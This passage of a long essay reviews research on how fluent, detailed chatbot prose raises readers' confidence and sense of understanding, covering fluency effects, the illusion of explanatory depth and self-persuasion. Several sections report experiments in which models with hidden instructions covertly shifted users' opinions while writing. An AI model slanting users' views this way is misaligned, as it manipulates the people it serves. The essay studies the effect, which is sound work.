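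But the students in the 1999 experiment found the rhyming and altered sayings equally easy to understand. That is some evidence against an explanation based on ease, and the paper suggested that people treat beauty as a sign of truth. In *Rhyme as reason*, Blohm (2023) tracked readers' eye movements and found that rhyming couplets seemed more meaningful but weren't easier to read overall. Differences in how long readers looked at the rhyming words explained only part of the effect.

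### Long words and good lecturers

In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) took personal statements from graduate school applications and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with their longest synonyms. Seventy-one Stanford students each read one version and decided whether to admit the applicant. On a scale from −7 (a confident rejection) to +7 (a confident acceptance), the original statements averaged 0.67 and the versions with the most replacements averaged −2.1. He also replaced the long words in a sociology abstract with shorter ones, much as a chatbot might if asked to simplify it. Readers rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7 for the simplified abstract, compared with 4.26 for the original.

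These results are weaker than their fame suggests. The paper reports a p-value below 0.05 for the admissions experiment, but the test statistic corresponds to about 0.09. Oppenheimer tested whether difficulty of reading explained the lower ratings, and found reliable evidence for this in only one of the three experiments that varied the wording. His students judged applicants and authors, so the experiments don't show that simpler wording makes a claim more believable.

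Oppenheimer's last experiment is perhaps the most relevant to chatbots. He printed an essay on a printer that was low on toner, so readers could see why it was hard to read. They rated its author as more intelligent than readers of a clean copy did (5.0 versus 4.0). Oppenheimer's explanation is that they tried to allow for the bad printing and overcorrected. A manager who knows that chatbots write smoothly about everything has an equally obvious reason why her page reads easily, so she might discount that ease. But only 27 students took part, and noticing streaky ink may be easier than keeping in mind that good prose now takes little effort to produce.

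People can also mistake ease for understanding. In an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues (2013), described in the review *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, students thought they had learned more from a lecturer who stood upright and made eye contact, but they had not. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues report the same pattern in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. These students overrated their knowledge, much like people who think they know how a zip works until they have to explain it.

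### The font that was supposed to make people think

If people are more likely to believe text that is easy to read, they might think more carefully when text is hard to read. In 2007 Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the students had to work out the price of the ball. Most people first think of ten cents, but the answer is five. Of the students who read the puzzles in a clear font, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in a font that was hard to read.

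But when Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, they found that the font made no difference to how many puzzles people solved. This fits a wider pattern that *Disfluent presentations lead to the creation of more false memories* describes. Hard-to-read text often changes people's judgments, such as how difficult or dangerous they think something is, but it rarely changes how well they do a task.

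So there is little reason to think that smooth text misleads people by stopping them from thinking carefully, and a hard-to-read font would not protect the manager. The finding that statements seem truer when they are easier to process still stands, because the puzzles tested something else. Still, legibility is a poor stand-in for what chatbots do. The manager's notes and the chatbot's page may well have been in the same font, but they differed in wording, order and completeness. Improve with Metacognition's *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* (2016) argues that researchers should study realistic differences, such as those between lecturers, instead of contrived laboratory effects.

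### Is ease a fair sign of truth?

Reber and Unkelbach think it is usually sensible to believe statements that are easy to process. They consider statements that have become easy through repetition. If repetition has the same effect on true and false statements, the chance that an easy statement is true equals the share of true statements among all those a person has encountered. If that share is above half, someone who tends to believe easy statements will do better than someone who guesses.

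They illustrate this with an experiment in which people judged about 60% of repeated statements to be true. At that rate, people would be right 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) if 90% of the statements they met were true, but only 40% of the time if none were.

There are two reasons to expect most statements to be true. First, there is one correct figure for the height of the Great Pyramid and countless incorrect ones, so people should hear the correct figure more often than any particular wrong one. Second, speakers mostly say what they believe. Reber and Unkelbach accept that advertising and political campaigns are exceptions.

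Ease itself contributes little to this argument. If repetition makes true and false statements equally easy to read, then among statements a person has met before, ease has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, meaning it is no evidence of truth. Ease shows only that she has met the claim before, and whether that is a reason to believe it depends on where she met it. The manager's page felt familiar partly because it restated the claim she herself had just typed.

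Ease looks much better as evidence if we count every possible statement, including those the person has never met. A reviewer of Reber and Unkelbach's paper gave an example in which one statement in a thousand is true, and people become familiar with a third of the true statements but only one in a thousand of the false ones. A familiar statement then has a 25% chance of being true. It is still probably false, but it is 250 times as likely to be true as a statement picked at random. That gain exists only because false statements so rarely become familiar, and a chatbot that will write up any claim on request makes this less rare.

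Coherence can also make text easier to read. People find it easier to process groups of words that belong together, and claims that contradict each other can't all be true, so a passage that is hard to follow may deserve suspicion. But AI can now turn a muddled argument into a passage that reads easily. *AI-Generated "Slop" in Online Biomedical Science Educational Videos* predicts a similar change in teaching videos. Awkward delivery probably makes students less likely to trust bad AI-made videos now, but that protection should weaken as the videos improve.

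How easily an individual sentence reads may still be a decent guide to whether it is true. Even when GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories, most of its claims were accurate, so a reader who accepts each sentence because it reads well will usually be right. But she would be wrong to treat that ease as evidence for the conclusion, because an argument for the opposite conclusion would have read just as well.

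Readers could in principle learn to stop treating ease of reading as a sign of truth. Unkelbach (2007) trained people on statements they already knew to be true or false. All the false ones were easy to read and all the true ones were hard to read. Afterwards, people believed unfamiliar statements more when they were hard to read. What they learned about legibility also carried over to repetition. But these people knew during training which statements were false, and the manager will seldom find out which of her well-written pages were wrong.

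Getting used to fluent prose might weaken its effect a little, even without feedback. Hansen and colleagues found that ease of reading affected judgments of truth most when it was surprising, for instance when a very clear statement followed several less clear ones. People who read chatbot prose all day may stop being impressed by it. Or each polished page may keep surprising them, because they see it just after writing their own rough version of the same thought.

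### Longer answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied what readers infer from a model's explanations. Across several experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now several generations old. The researchers also measured each model's internal confidence, which users don't normally see, from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

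With ordinary explanations, people could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Across random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, participants were more confident in the correct one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence was higher for the correct one 75% to 78% of the time. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right.

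For the last result, the researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Someone who expects a chatbot to do better may be making a reasonable guess from experience.

Differences in question difficulty don't explain the effect of length, because different people saw the same questions with explanations of different lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People trusted answers with long explanations more than answers with short ones, and answers with short explanations more than answers with none. The Bayes factor for long against short was 25, so the data were 25 times more probable if length mattered than if it didn't.

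Long explanations didn't help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. People rated a correct answer above an incorrect one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, and the statistical evidence favoured no real difference. We should expect this if a model can explain a wrong answer at the same length as a right one, which would make length almost useless as evidence, but people still gave it some weight.

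People were also less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In that subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' true accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong. Their own answers did not improve, because most knew too little about the subjects to correct the model. The improvement was also simulated, since no participant used a model whose wording matched its confidence throughout.

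Length is different from fluency. A 115-word explanation takes more effort to read than a 34-word one and usually contains more reasons. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people used length as a shallow cue, which would have a similar effect on confidence without the text feeling easy to read. Also, the participants were judging the model's answers, whereas the manager was judging her own opinion.

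### Detail, tone and the reader's own view

Wu and colleagues did ask people about their own beliefs. Their 304 participants rated each of 24 claims, half factual and half matters of opinion, before and after reading a prewritten AI response to it. A sparse response had one source and one fact, and a detailed one had at least two of each, plus statistics. Both kinds came in hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral and emphatic ("Undoubtedly") versions.

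The same kind of text could strengthen a person's view or reverse it, depending on whether it supported or opposed that view. The AI supported the person's starting view in about 57% of cases, and in roughly half of those the person came to hold it more strongly (28.7% of all responses). When the AI opposed the starting view, people changed sides nearly half the time (21.0% of all responses).

Some of the reinforcement is probably noise. People moved away from the AI's position in 19.3% of cases, or 12.2% after allowing for those who had misread which side the AI was on. If ratings drift that much away from the AI's position, some of the movement toward it must be drift as well. No group rated the claims twice without reading an AI response, so we can't subtract the drift.

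| Compared with | Response | Extra movement towards the AI, on a 100-point scale | Odds of changing sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Detailed | 3.7 points | 2.4 times as high |
| Hedged | Neutral | 5.8 points | 2.1 times as high |
| Hedged | Emphatic | 3.4 points | No reliable difference |

Wu and colleagues think that an emphatic tone may strengthen people's convictions without getting them to change sides. Their movement scores can't show whether this is true, because they combine people the AI supported with people it contradicted. The two groups also had different amounts of room to move, since someone who is 70% sure of a claim can rise by at most 30 points if the AI agrees but can fall by up to 70 if it disagrees. People who began with a strong belief moved less, which suggests that a half-formed hunch like the manager's is easier to shift than a settled conviction.

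The effect of detail also doesn't show that people believed too much, because the detailed responses contained additional facts and sources, which are often good reasons to change one's mind. The AI was always right on the factual claims, and the share of people on the correct side rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. People who became surer about those claims were usually becoming surer of something true, although nobody had told them that the AI was reliable.

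### What researchers have not separated

A chatbot that elaborates an opinion usually makes it longer, more detailed, more assured and easier to read all at once. The experiments so far varied some of these features, often in combination, and they asked people to judge different things:

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What else may have changed | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
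| Reber and Schwarz | Colour of the text | Little | Truth of simple geographical claims |
| McGlone and Tofighbakhsh | Rhyme | Beauty of the wording | Accuracy of unfamiliar sayings |
| Oppenheimer | Length of words | Precision and naturalness | The applicant or author |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Length of explanation | Number of reasons | Whether the model was right |
| Wu and colleagues | Facts, sources and tone | Length | Their own beliefs |

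The cleanest test of reading ease used statements about which people had no strong views. The experiment on people's own beliefs changed the evidence as well as the style. Few studies have tested the manager's situation by varying only the fluency of a text that supports what the reader already thinks.

A fairly simple experiment could test this directly. Researchers could ask people with the same hunch to write down five reasons for it. One group would then reread their own notes, a second would read a polished version with only those five reasons, and a third would read a polished version that added five more. Everyone would state their confidence in the hunch before and after reading. If confidence rose more in the second group than in the first, the difference would come from the prose.

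## The illusion of explanatory depth and understanding borrowed from a tool

The chatbot's page may also change how well the manager thinks she understands remote work. Suppose it explains that handovers are slow because questions sit unanswered overnight and small mistakes pile up in the meantime. This makes sense to her, and she feels she could explain it to her boss. But if he asked why a shared document wouldn't solve the problem, or how many questions wait until morning, she might not be able to answer.

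Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. People tend to think they understand how something works better than they do, until they try to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, their participants went through these steps:

1. They learned to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
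2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers.
3. They wrote out how four of those things worked, step by step, showing how each step led to the next.
4. They answered a question that required them to understand the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

Rozenblit and Keil ran several versions of this procedure and found that people rated their understanding lower after explaining than before. People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), stories (such as film plots) or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

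One reason may be that it is hard to tell when an explanation is complete. Someone who tries to recall the capital of Australia finds out at once whether she can, but an explanation can be given at many levels of detail. Mattes and Pieschl (2022) point out in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks* that a simple account of blood circulation is good enough for young children, while a medical student could write a thesis on a small part of it. A person who knows only the simple account can easily feel that she understands circulation fully.

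People may also confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how its parts work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a wireless speaker works while trying to connect a phone to it. He wants to know what to press and has no interest in radio waves. People also seem to count what others know as partly their own. *Too humble for words* describes experiments in which people thought they could explain a natural phenomenon better if they had heard that experts understood it.

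All of this could apply to the manager. She knows how to run a remote team, she can briefly explain what goes wrong, and she probably assumes an economist has worked out the rest.

### Explaining a policy

If people hold strong opinions because they think they understand an issue, showing them that they don't might soften those opinions. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 198 Americans and six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Participants rated how well they understood each policy, explained in detail how two of the policies worked, and rated their understanding again. Their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Among the 87 people who also gave their position both times, the average extremity of those positions fell from 1.41 to 1.28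 on a scale from 0 to 3.

In a second experiment, with 112 people, some explained how a policy worked and others listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Only those who explained became more moderate. Among those who listed reasons, the sense of understanding fell only slightly, mainly because a few people couldn't think of any. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that people can give a reason without knowing much, because it can rest on a value, a rumour or a general principle. The manager's page is mostly reasons, and she could agree with all of them without finding out whether she knows how remote work affects output.

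This result became well known, but later studies have not reproduced the part about moderation. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and repeated a third experiment about donations to political groups. Explaining a policy again made people feel they understood it less, but their positions stayed just as extreme. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, found that, among 5,139 people in Hong Kong, positions were more extreme when people had set out their understanding of a policy.

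So people can discover that they understand a policy less well than they thought and keep the same opinion of it, which is not always a mistake. *Too humble for words* argues that this kind of exercise can lower people's confidence too far, because most of what anyone knows about society comes from other people. Someone who can't explain how a vaccine produces immunity may still have excellent grounds for believing that it does. If economists had settled the question of remote work and the manager knew their answer, she could be right to be 90% sure without being able to explain the mechanism. But her evidence is a few frustrating months and a page she asked for, so she can't justify her confidence this way.

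Feeling ignorant may still change whom people listen to. In *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion*, Meyers, Turpin and colleagues made people feel less knowledgeable and found that they then took more notice of economists, even when the knowledge in question was unrelated to the economic issue. A manager who feels she has mastered the subject might therefore be less inclined to ask an expert.

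### Taking the internet's knowledge for one's own

Search engines gave people quick explanations long before chatbots did. In 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil published nine experiments on how searching online affects how well people think they can explain things. As Fisher describes them, half of the participants looked up answers to questions such as why the moon has phases, while the other half received the same answers without searching. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without help, and the people who had searched rated themselves higher.

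Since both groups had the same information, the difference came from the act of searching. It appeared even when the search turned up nothing useful. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, found the same effect in four experiments. In the last one, some people did no searching but saw a list of search results with short previews before they read the explanations. They were as confident as the people who had searched, perhaps because seeing the list made the explanations feel familiar. A chatbot usually answers without showing such a list, so this cause may not apply to it.

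*People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) reports eight more experiments, with 1,917 people. Some answered general knowledge questions with Google and others without it. The New Statesman (2022) reported that those who had used Google were more likely to agree with statements such as "I am smart" and to overestimate how they would do in a later quiz without it. Ward thinks search is so fast that people forget they searched. In one of the experiments, people who had used Google were worse at remembering which answers they had looked up than people who had used Wikipedia, according to PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*. Their mistakes were more often to credit their own memory with things they had found online. If speed is the cause, a chatbot that answers in full sentences should have at least as strong an effect.

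Fisher and his co-authors did not ask people to give the explanations they felt able to give, so the people who searched may have felt more able than the others without overrating themselves. In 2021 Stephanie Pieschl scored people's actual answers and found that people overrated their answers more when they used the internet. Mattes and Pieschl then repeated her test with 166 people, who answered some of the same questions with and without the internet. Participants rated their confidence that each answer was good, both before and after writing it, and independent raters scored the answers. Before writing, people overrated their answers by 0.60 points on a seven-point scale with the internet and by 0.25 without it. The differences between the conditions before and after writing were both small (under 0.2 standard deviations) and significant only on a one-sided test.

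These experiments measured people's opinion of their own abilities, while *Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making* measured confidence in particular answers. Among people with a wrong answer, the share who felt confident or very confident rose from 55.3% before searching to 82.0% afterwards. Searching also improved accuracy, from 636 correct answers out of 905 to 750. Among people who were right, the confident share rose from 61.6% to 95.5%. So after a search, high confidence was only about 1.2 times as common among people who were right as among people who were wrong (95.5 ÷ 82.0), which makes it very weak evidence that an answer is correct.

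### When the chatbot does the explaining

In Rozenblit and Keil's procedure, people notice the gaps in their knowledge because they have to write the explanation. The manager didn't have to, because the chatbot wrote it for her. If producing an explanation is what corrects the illusion, people who get their explanations from a chatbot should keep overrating their understanding. They might even overrate it more, with a good explanation in front of them. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* makes a similar argument about students who watch someone else explain a topic.

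This hypothesis is reasonable, but there are reasons to doubt it. Reading an explanation can also expose gaps in the reader's understanding. If the page lists four ways new staff learn from colleagues and the manager had thought of only one, she may realise how little she knew. The page may also teach her something, and then she would be right to rate her understanding higher.

Writing out an answer does not always correct people's overconfidence, either. In Mattes and Pieschl's experiment, people without the internet overrated their answers by the same 0.25 points before and after writing them. Their estimates became more accurate when the researchers showed them the raters' scoring guide, which described what poor and thorough answers contained. Perhaps people need to know what a full explanation looks like before they can see that theirs falls short. A chatbot's explanation could give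 them that standard if they compared it with their own.

Researchers could test this directly by asking people to rate their understanding of a topic and then splitting them into three groups. One group would explain the topic in writing, another would get an explanation from a chatbot, and the third would do an unrelated task. Everyone would then rate their understanding again and explain the topic without help. The hypothesis predicts that the chatbot group's ratings would stay high even if its explanations were no better than the third group's.

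Scientists could fall for the same illusion. In a 2024 essay in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argued that researchers who rely on AI may produce more while understanding less. Besides the illusion of explanatory depth, they warned of two others. In an illusion of exploratory breadth, researchers think they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit their AI tools. In an illusion of objectivity, they think a tool has no point of view, although it reflects its training data and the people who built it. The manager could make the same mistakes if she took the five drawbacks on her page for a complete list, or the chatbot for a neutral observer.

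Messeri and Crockett made an argument but did not measure how common these illusions are. The concern is older than chatbots. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argued that scientists may overrate how deeply they understand their subjects, and *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the problem will grow as outside information becomes easier to get. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) questions whether scientists in general suffer from such illusions. He argues that every explanation leaves something out, and that scientists who treat their explanations as provisional know this. By the same reasoning, the manager doesn't need a complete theory of office work, and she is under an illusion only if she thinks she understands more than she does.

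### Misjudging work done with AI

*Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes two experiments by Daniela Fernandes and colleagues. In the first, 246 Americans answered 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. They scored about 13 on average, roughly three points more than people who had taken the same test earlier without AI, but they thought they had scored about 17.

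People working without AI often overrate themselves too, so ChatGPT may not have caused the whole four-point gap. In the second experiment, some of the 452 participants worked without AI, and participants could earn a bonus for estimating their scores accurately. Those with ChatGPT again did better than the others and again overestimated their scores. Without AI, the weakest participants overestimated the most, as usual, but with ChatGPT, weak and strong participants overestimated by similar amounts. In the first experiment, people with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but judged their scores less accurately.

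It isn't clear whether these participants were overrating their own skill at logic or ChatGPT's. Most of them pasted the question into the chat and accepted the answer, so an estimate of 17 may mainly reflect how good they thought ChatGPT was. That would be the mistake Steyvers and colleagues found, in which people expected language models to be right more often than the models were. These participants were also about as confident on the questions they got wrong as on those they got right, so their confidence gave them little help in deciding which answers to check.

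Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people would still admit ignorance when an AI offered them an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that the AI nearly always got wrong. Participants could leave any question unanswered.

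In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a repeat with prewritten wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The advice had much the same effect when it appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it.

Only one of the experiments measured confidence. Half of its participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, with nothing gained or lost for declining:

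| Condition | Declined to answer | Answered correctly | Average confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

Without AI, people's average confidence was close to the share of questions they got right. With AI, it was more than seven times that share when no money was at stake. The confidence ratings weren't exactly probabilities, but the rating scale is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

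Under the payment rule, the advice would also cost people money. Someone who wants to make money should answer only when she is more than 50% sure. At the rates in the table, people with AI would lose about 38 cents over the six questions, and people without it would lose about 8 cents. So even without AI, people guessed more often than they should have.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the AI's advice was wrong, participants weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But the participants didn't know the researchers had picked questions that the AI would get wrong. When the team tried several leading models on the same questions, all of them failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. Someone used to models like these has some reason to trust a confident answer about a film. Her confidence in this experiment would be far higher than her accuracy, but perhaps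 not far higher than her evidence supported.

On the other hand, some people must have given up right answers. In the experiments that scored accuracy, people without AI or money at stake got 27.5% of the questions right, compared with 9.2% for people with AI. Accuracy would not have fallen if the AI had only filled gaps in their knowledge. Offering money for right answers made people consult the AI a little less and improved their accuracy, so they could evidently resist its advice to some extent when they had a reason to.

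The drop in "I don't know" answers may be the result most relevant to the manager. Before the chat, she could have told her boss that she had a hunch but wasn't sure. Once she has a page of reasons, saying so may feel less natural, even if she learned little from them. The experiment can't show whether this happens with opinions, because the people asked about a turtle had no view to defend and relied on the AI for the whole answer.

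### Learning more without feeling wiser

Other experiments found that people learned from AI without overrating what they had learned. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at an American college up to 35 minutes to learn about and write an essay on blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing. Half could use AI, mostly GPT-4o. All then took a test without help. Students without AI answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, and access to AI added 6.7 percentage points. About three quarters of that advantage remained a week later.

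Before the test, the students rated their knowledge of the topic from 0 to 10. In the group without AI, the average had risen from 1.56 to 4.79 while they studied. Access to AI changed this rating by only 0.02 points. So the students with AI knew more than the others but didn't think they did, the opposite of what we would expect from the hypothesis about chatbots and explanation.

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, found something similar with job application letters. After a short lesson on clear writing, 2,238 people practised by rewriting a letter with an AI tool, practised alone, or did not practise. Then, as a test, everyone rewrote a new letter without AI. Those who had practised with the tool typed about a quarter as much during practice as those who had practised alone, but their test letters were 0.38 standard deviations better. The advantage was just as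 large the next day. In a later experiment, people who only looked at a letter the AI had improved did as well as people who had practised with the tool, so people seem to have learned from seeing the examples.

People who had practised with AI rated their writing skill, and how much they had learned, about the same as everyone else did. Lira and colleagues conclude that the tool created no "illusion of mastery".

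The order of events may matter here. Participants judged their skill after writing a whole letter without help, so they had already had the experience that is supposed to correct the illusion. Contractor and Reyes's students had just written an essay, though some had used AI to draft it. Fernandes and colleagues' participants estimated their scores after answering every question with access to ChatGPT.

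| Experiment | What people judged | What they had just done | Effect of AI on actual performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues | Their score on logic questions | Answered with ChatGPT | Better, but about 4 points out of 20 below their own estimate |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Confidence in each answer | Answered with wrong AI advice available | Much worse |
| Contractor and Reyes | Their knowledge of a topic | Wrote an essay with AI available | Better on a test without AI |
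| Lira and colleagues | Their writing skill | Wrote a letter without AI | Better on that letter |

This fits the idea that people need to do some of the work themselves to see what they can do, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to settle whether it is true. Someone rating her own knowledge is thinking about herself, while someone estimating a joint score is also thinking about the chatbot. Judging a letter is also easier than judging an answer to a hard logic question. People use AI differently even within one experiment. Contractor and Reyes found that 57% of students with access had ChatGPT explain concepts and 31% had it draft text. The manager's request was closer to drafting.

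### From feeling able to explain to feeling sure

A person who overrates her understanding could become too sure of her opinions as a result. If the manager thinks she now understands how remote work affects output, she may treat her hunch as an informed judgment, and her confidence in it could rise from 60% to 75% without any new reason to believe it.

The evidence for this link is thin. In Fernbach and colleagues' first experiment, people whose sense of understanding fell the most were also the least certain of their positions afterwards. But the researchers asked about certainty only after the explanations, so they couldn't tell whether anyone had become less certain. They didn't ask about certainty in their second experiment, which Crawford and Ruscio repeated twice. The failed replications therefore show that people's positions did not become more moderate, but they don't show whether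 people became less sure of them.

Those experiments also lowered people's sense of understanding, whereas the worry about chatbots is that they raise it. Raising it may not simply have the opposite effect. Someone who fails to explain a policy can still keep her opinion because of her values or her party. If she follows a good explanation, she has a new reason to trust herself. Or she may treat the explanation as background to an opinion she had already formed, and feel better informed without becoming more confident in that opinion.

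## Writing out one's views with a model's help

The manager typed one sentence and the chatbot wrote the page. If she had spent half an hour writing it herself, she might also have ended up more convinced, because people often persuade themselves of a view by putting the case for it into words. To judge the chatbot's effect on her confidence, it helps to know how writing without one would have affected it.

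### How people persuade themselves

In 1954 the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King had students give short talks from prepared outlines while other students listened. One talk argued that the number of cinemas would soon fall sharply. On two of the three topics, the speakers moved further toward the talk's conclusion than the listeners did. Psychologists call this self-persuasion. In a 1956 follow-up, students who improvised a talk after reading a script changed their opinions more than students who read the script aloud. So the speakers didn't need to invent the arguments to be persuaded, but finding their own words and examples seems to have mattered.

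Tory Higgins and William Rholes showed in 1978 that choosing the words to describe something can change a person's own view of it, even if they give no reasons. Students read an ambiguous description of a man and then described him to someone they were told either liked or disliked him. They slanted their descriptions to suit the listener, and later their own memories and opinions of the man had shifted the same way. Students who knew the listener's opinion but wrote nothing showed no shift, so this "saying is believing" effect requires people to write the description themselves.

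Attitudes can become more extreme without any writing. Abraham Tesser's 1978 review described experiments in which people who spent a few minutes thinking about something they liked or disliked developed more extreme attitudes toward it than people whom the experimenters distracted. Tesser proposed that people think of new points that agree with their attitude and reinterpret those that don't. The participants came up with all the thoughts themselves, so these experiments can't show whether someone else's thoughts would have had the same effect. They also measured how extreme the attitudes were, rather than how confident people were in them.

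Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross (1980) gave people two case histories of firefighters. Some people read cases suggesting that risk-takers make better firefighters, and others read cases suggesting the opposite. Some participants then wrote an explanation of the pattern. When the researchers admitted that they had made up the cases, people tended to keep the belief, especially if they had written an explanation. Those who wrote nothing also kept some of it, perhaps because they had silently explained the pattern to themselves. The researchers had supplied the evidence, but participants probably kept the belief because of their own explanations.

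The last of these classic experiments points the other way. In 1980 Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people quiz questions with two possible answers. Writing down a reason for the chosen answer had no clear effect on people's overconfidence, while writing down a reason against it made them less overconfident. People had probably already thought of the supporting reasons when they chose their answer. If so, the manager would gain little confidence from listing the reasons she already had. A chatbot's list is different because it includes reasons she hadn't thought of.

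### Two predictions

These experiments support opposite predictions about what happens when AI does the writing.

One possibility is that the manager will persuade herself less, because the chatbot does the improvising and she is closer to the students who read a script aloud. She didn't search her memory for examples or work out how one point led to another, so the chatbot's text may influence her less than clumsier text she wrote herself.

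The other is that she would persuade herself more. She might have found only three reasons on her own. The chatbot found five and expressed them better, and because it wrote what she asked for, she may still regard the argument as her own.

Both predictions could be partly right. Suppose a reason she thinks of herself raises her confidence by 4 points and one from the chatbot raises it by 2. Three of her own would add 12 points, while five of the chatbot's would add 10 and eight would add 16. Which prediction is correct would depend on how much less each of the chatbot's reasons raises her confidence and how many more of them she gets. She may also rewrite some of the chatbot's reasons in her own words, which would make them more like her own.

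### When the model has its own opinion

Most experiments on writing with AI have tested models that push the writer toward a particular side whatever she thinks, rather than models that elaborate her own view. The best-known early study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, now many generations old, whenever they paused, and could accept them word by word. Hidden instructions made the model argue either that social media was good for society or that it was bad.

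People whose model favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The shifts in opinion were small, at 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable model and 0.19 for the critical one. Haste explains part of the effect on what people wrote, since those who finished quickest followed the model most. But people who spent four to six minutes on their posts still leaned toward the model's position.

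Jakesch and colleagues did not ask people for their opinions before the task, to avoid committing them to a position. They asked at the end what people had thought beforehand, but the model had slightly shifted even those answers. The average shift in opinion may therefore include both people who changed sides and people who became more extreme on the side they already held.

Even so, the writers in this experiment whose situation was most like the manager's are those who probably agreed with the model from the start. They accepted more of its suggestions than the others. Only 10% of them noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with the model. If the manager's page were one-sided, she would have trouble noticing.

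*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a larger follow-up study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, which comprised two experiments with 2,582 people. In the second, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with a version of GPT-4 slanted toward one side shifted from their earlier opinions toward that side, while the control group did not shift. Warning people about the slant, before or after they wrote, made no difference.

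The first experiment tested whether the arguments alone changed people's opinions. Everyone wrote about standardised tests in schools, some alone, some with suggestions from a model that favoured the tests, and some after reading a list of the same model's arguments. Compared with writing alone, the suggestions shifted opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and the list shifted them less. That fits self-persuasion, but people who saw suggestions may also have had the arguments fresher in mind, because the suggestions kept appearing while they wrote, whereas the list was gone by then.

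About 30% of the people shown suggestions did not accept any of the suggested words, yet the shift appeared even among them. So using the model's sentences as one's own can't fully explain it. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the mechanism. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find the model's arguments easier to recall.

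### Making a suggestion one's own

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how people think while writing with an opinionated model. They had 19 people write about social media with one, then interviewed them while replaying the session on screen. They also analysed 1,291 of the sessions that Jakesch and colleagues had recorded.

The interviews suggested a repeating sequence. A suggestion appears while the writer is still working out what to say, and she stops thinking to read it. She then asks herself whether she agrees with it, which is easier than asking what she thinks. If she agrees, or at least doesn't object, she often accepts it and adds an example from her own life.

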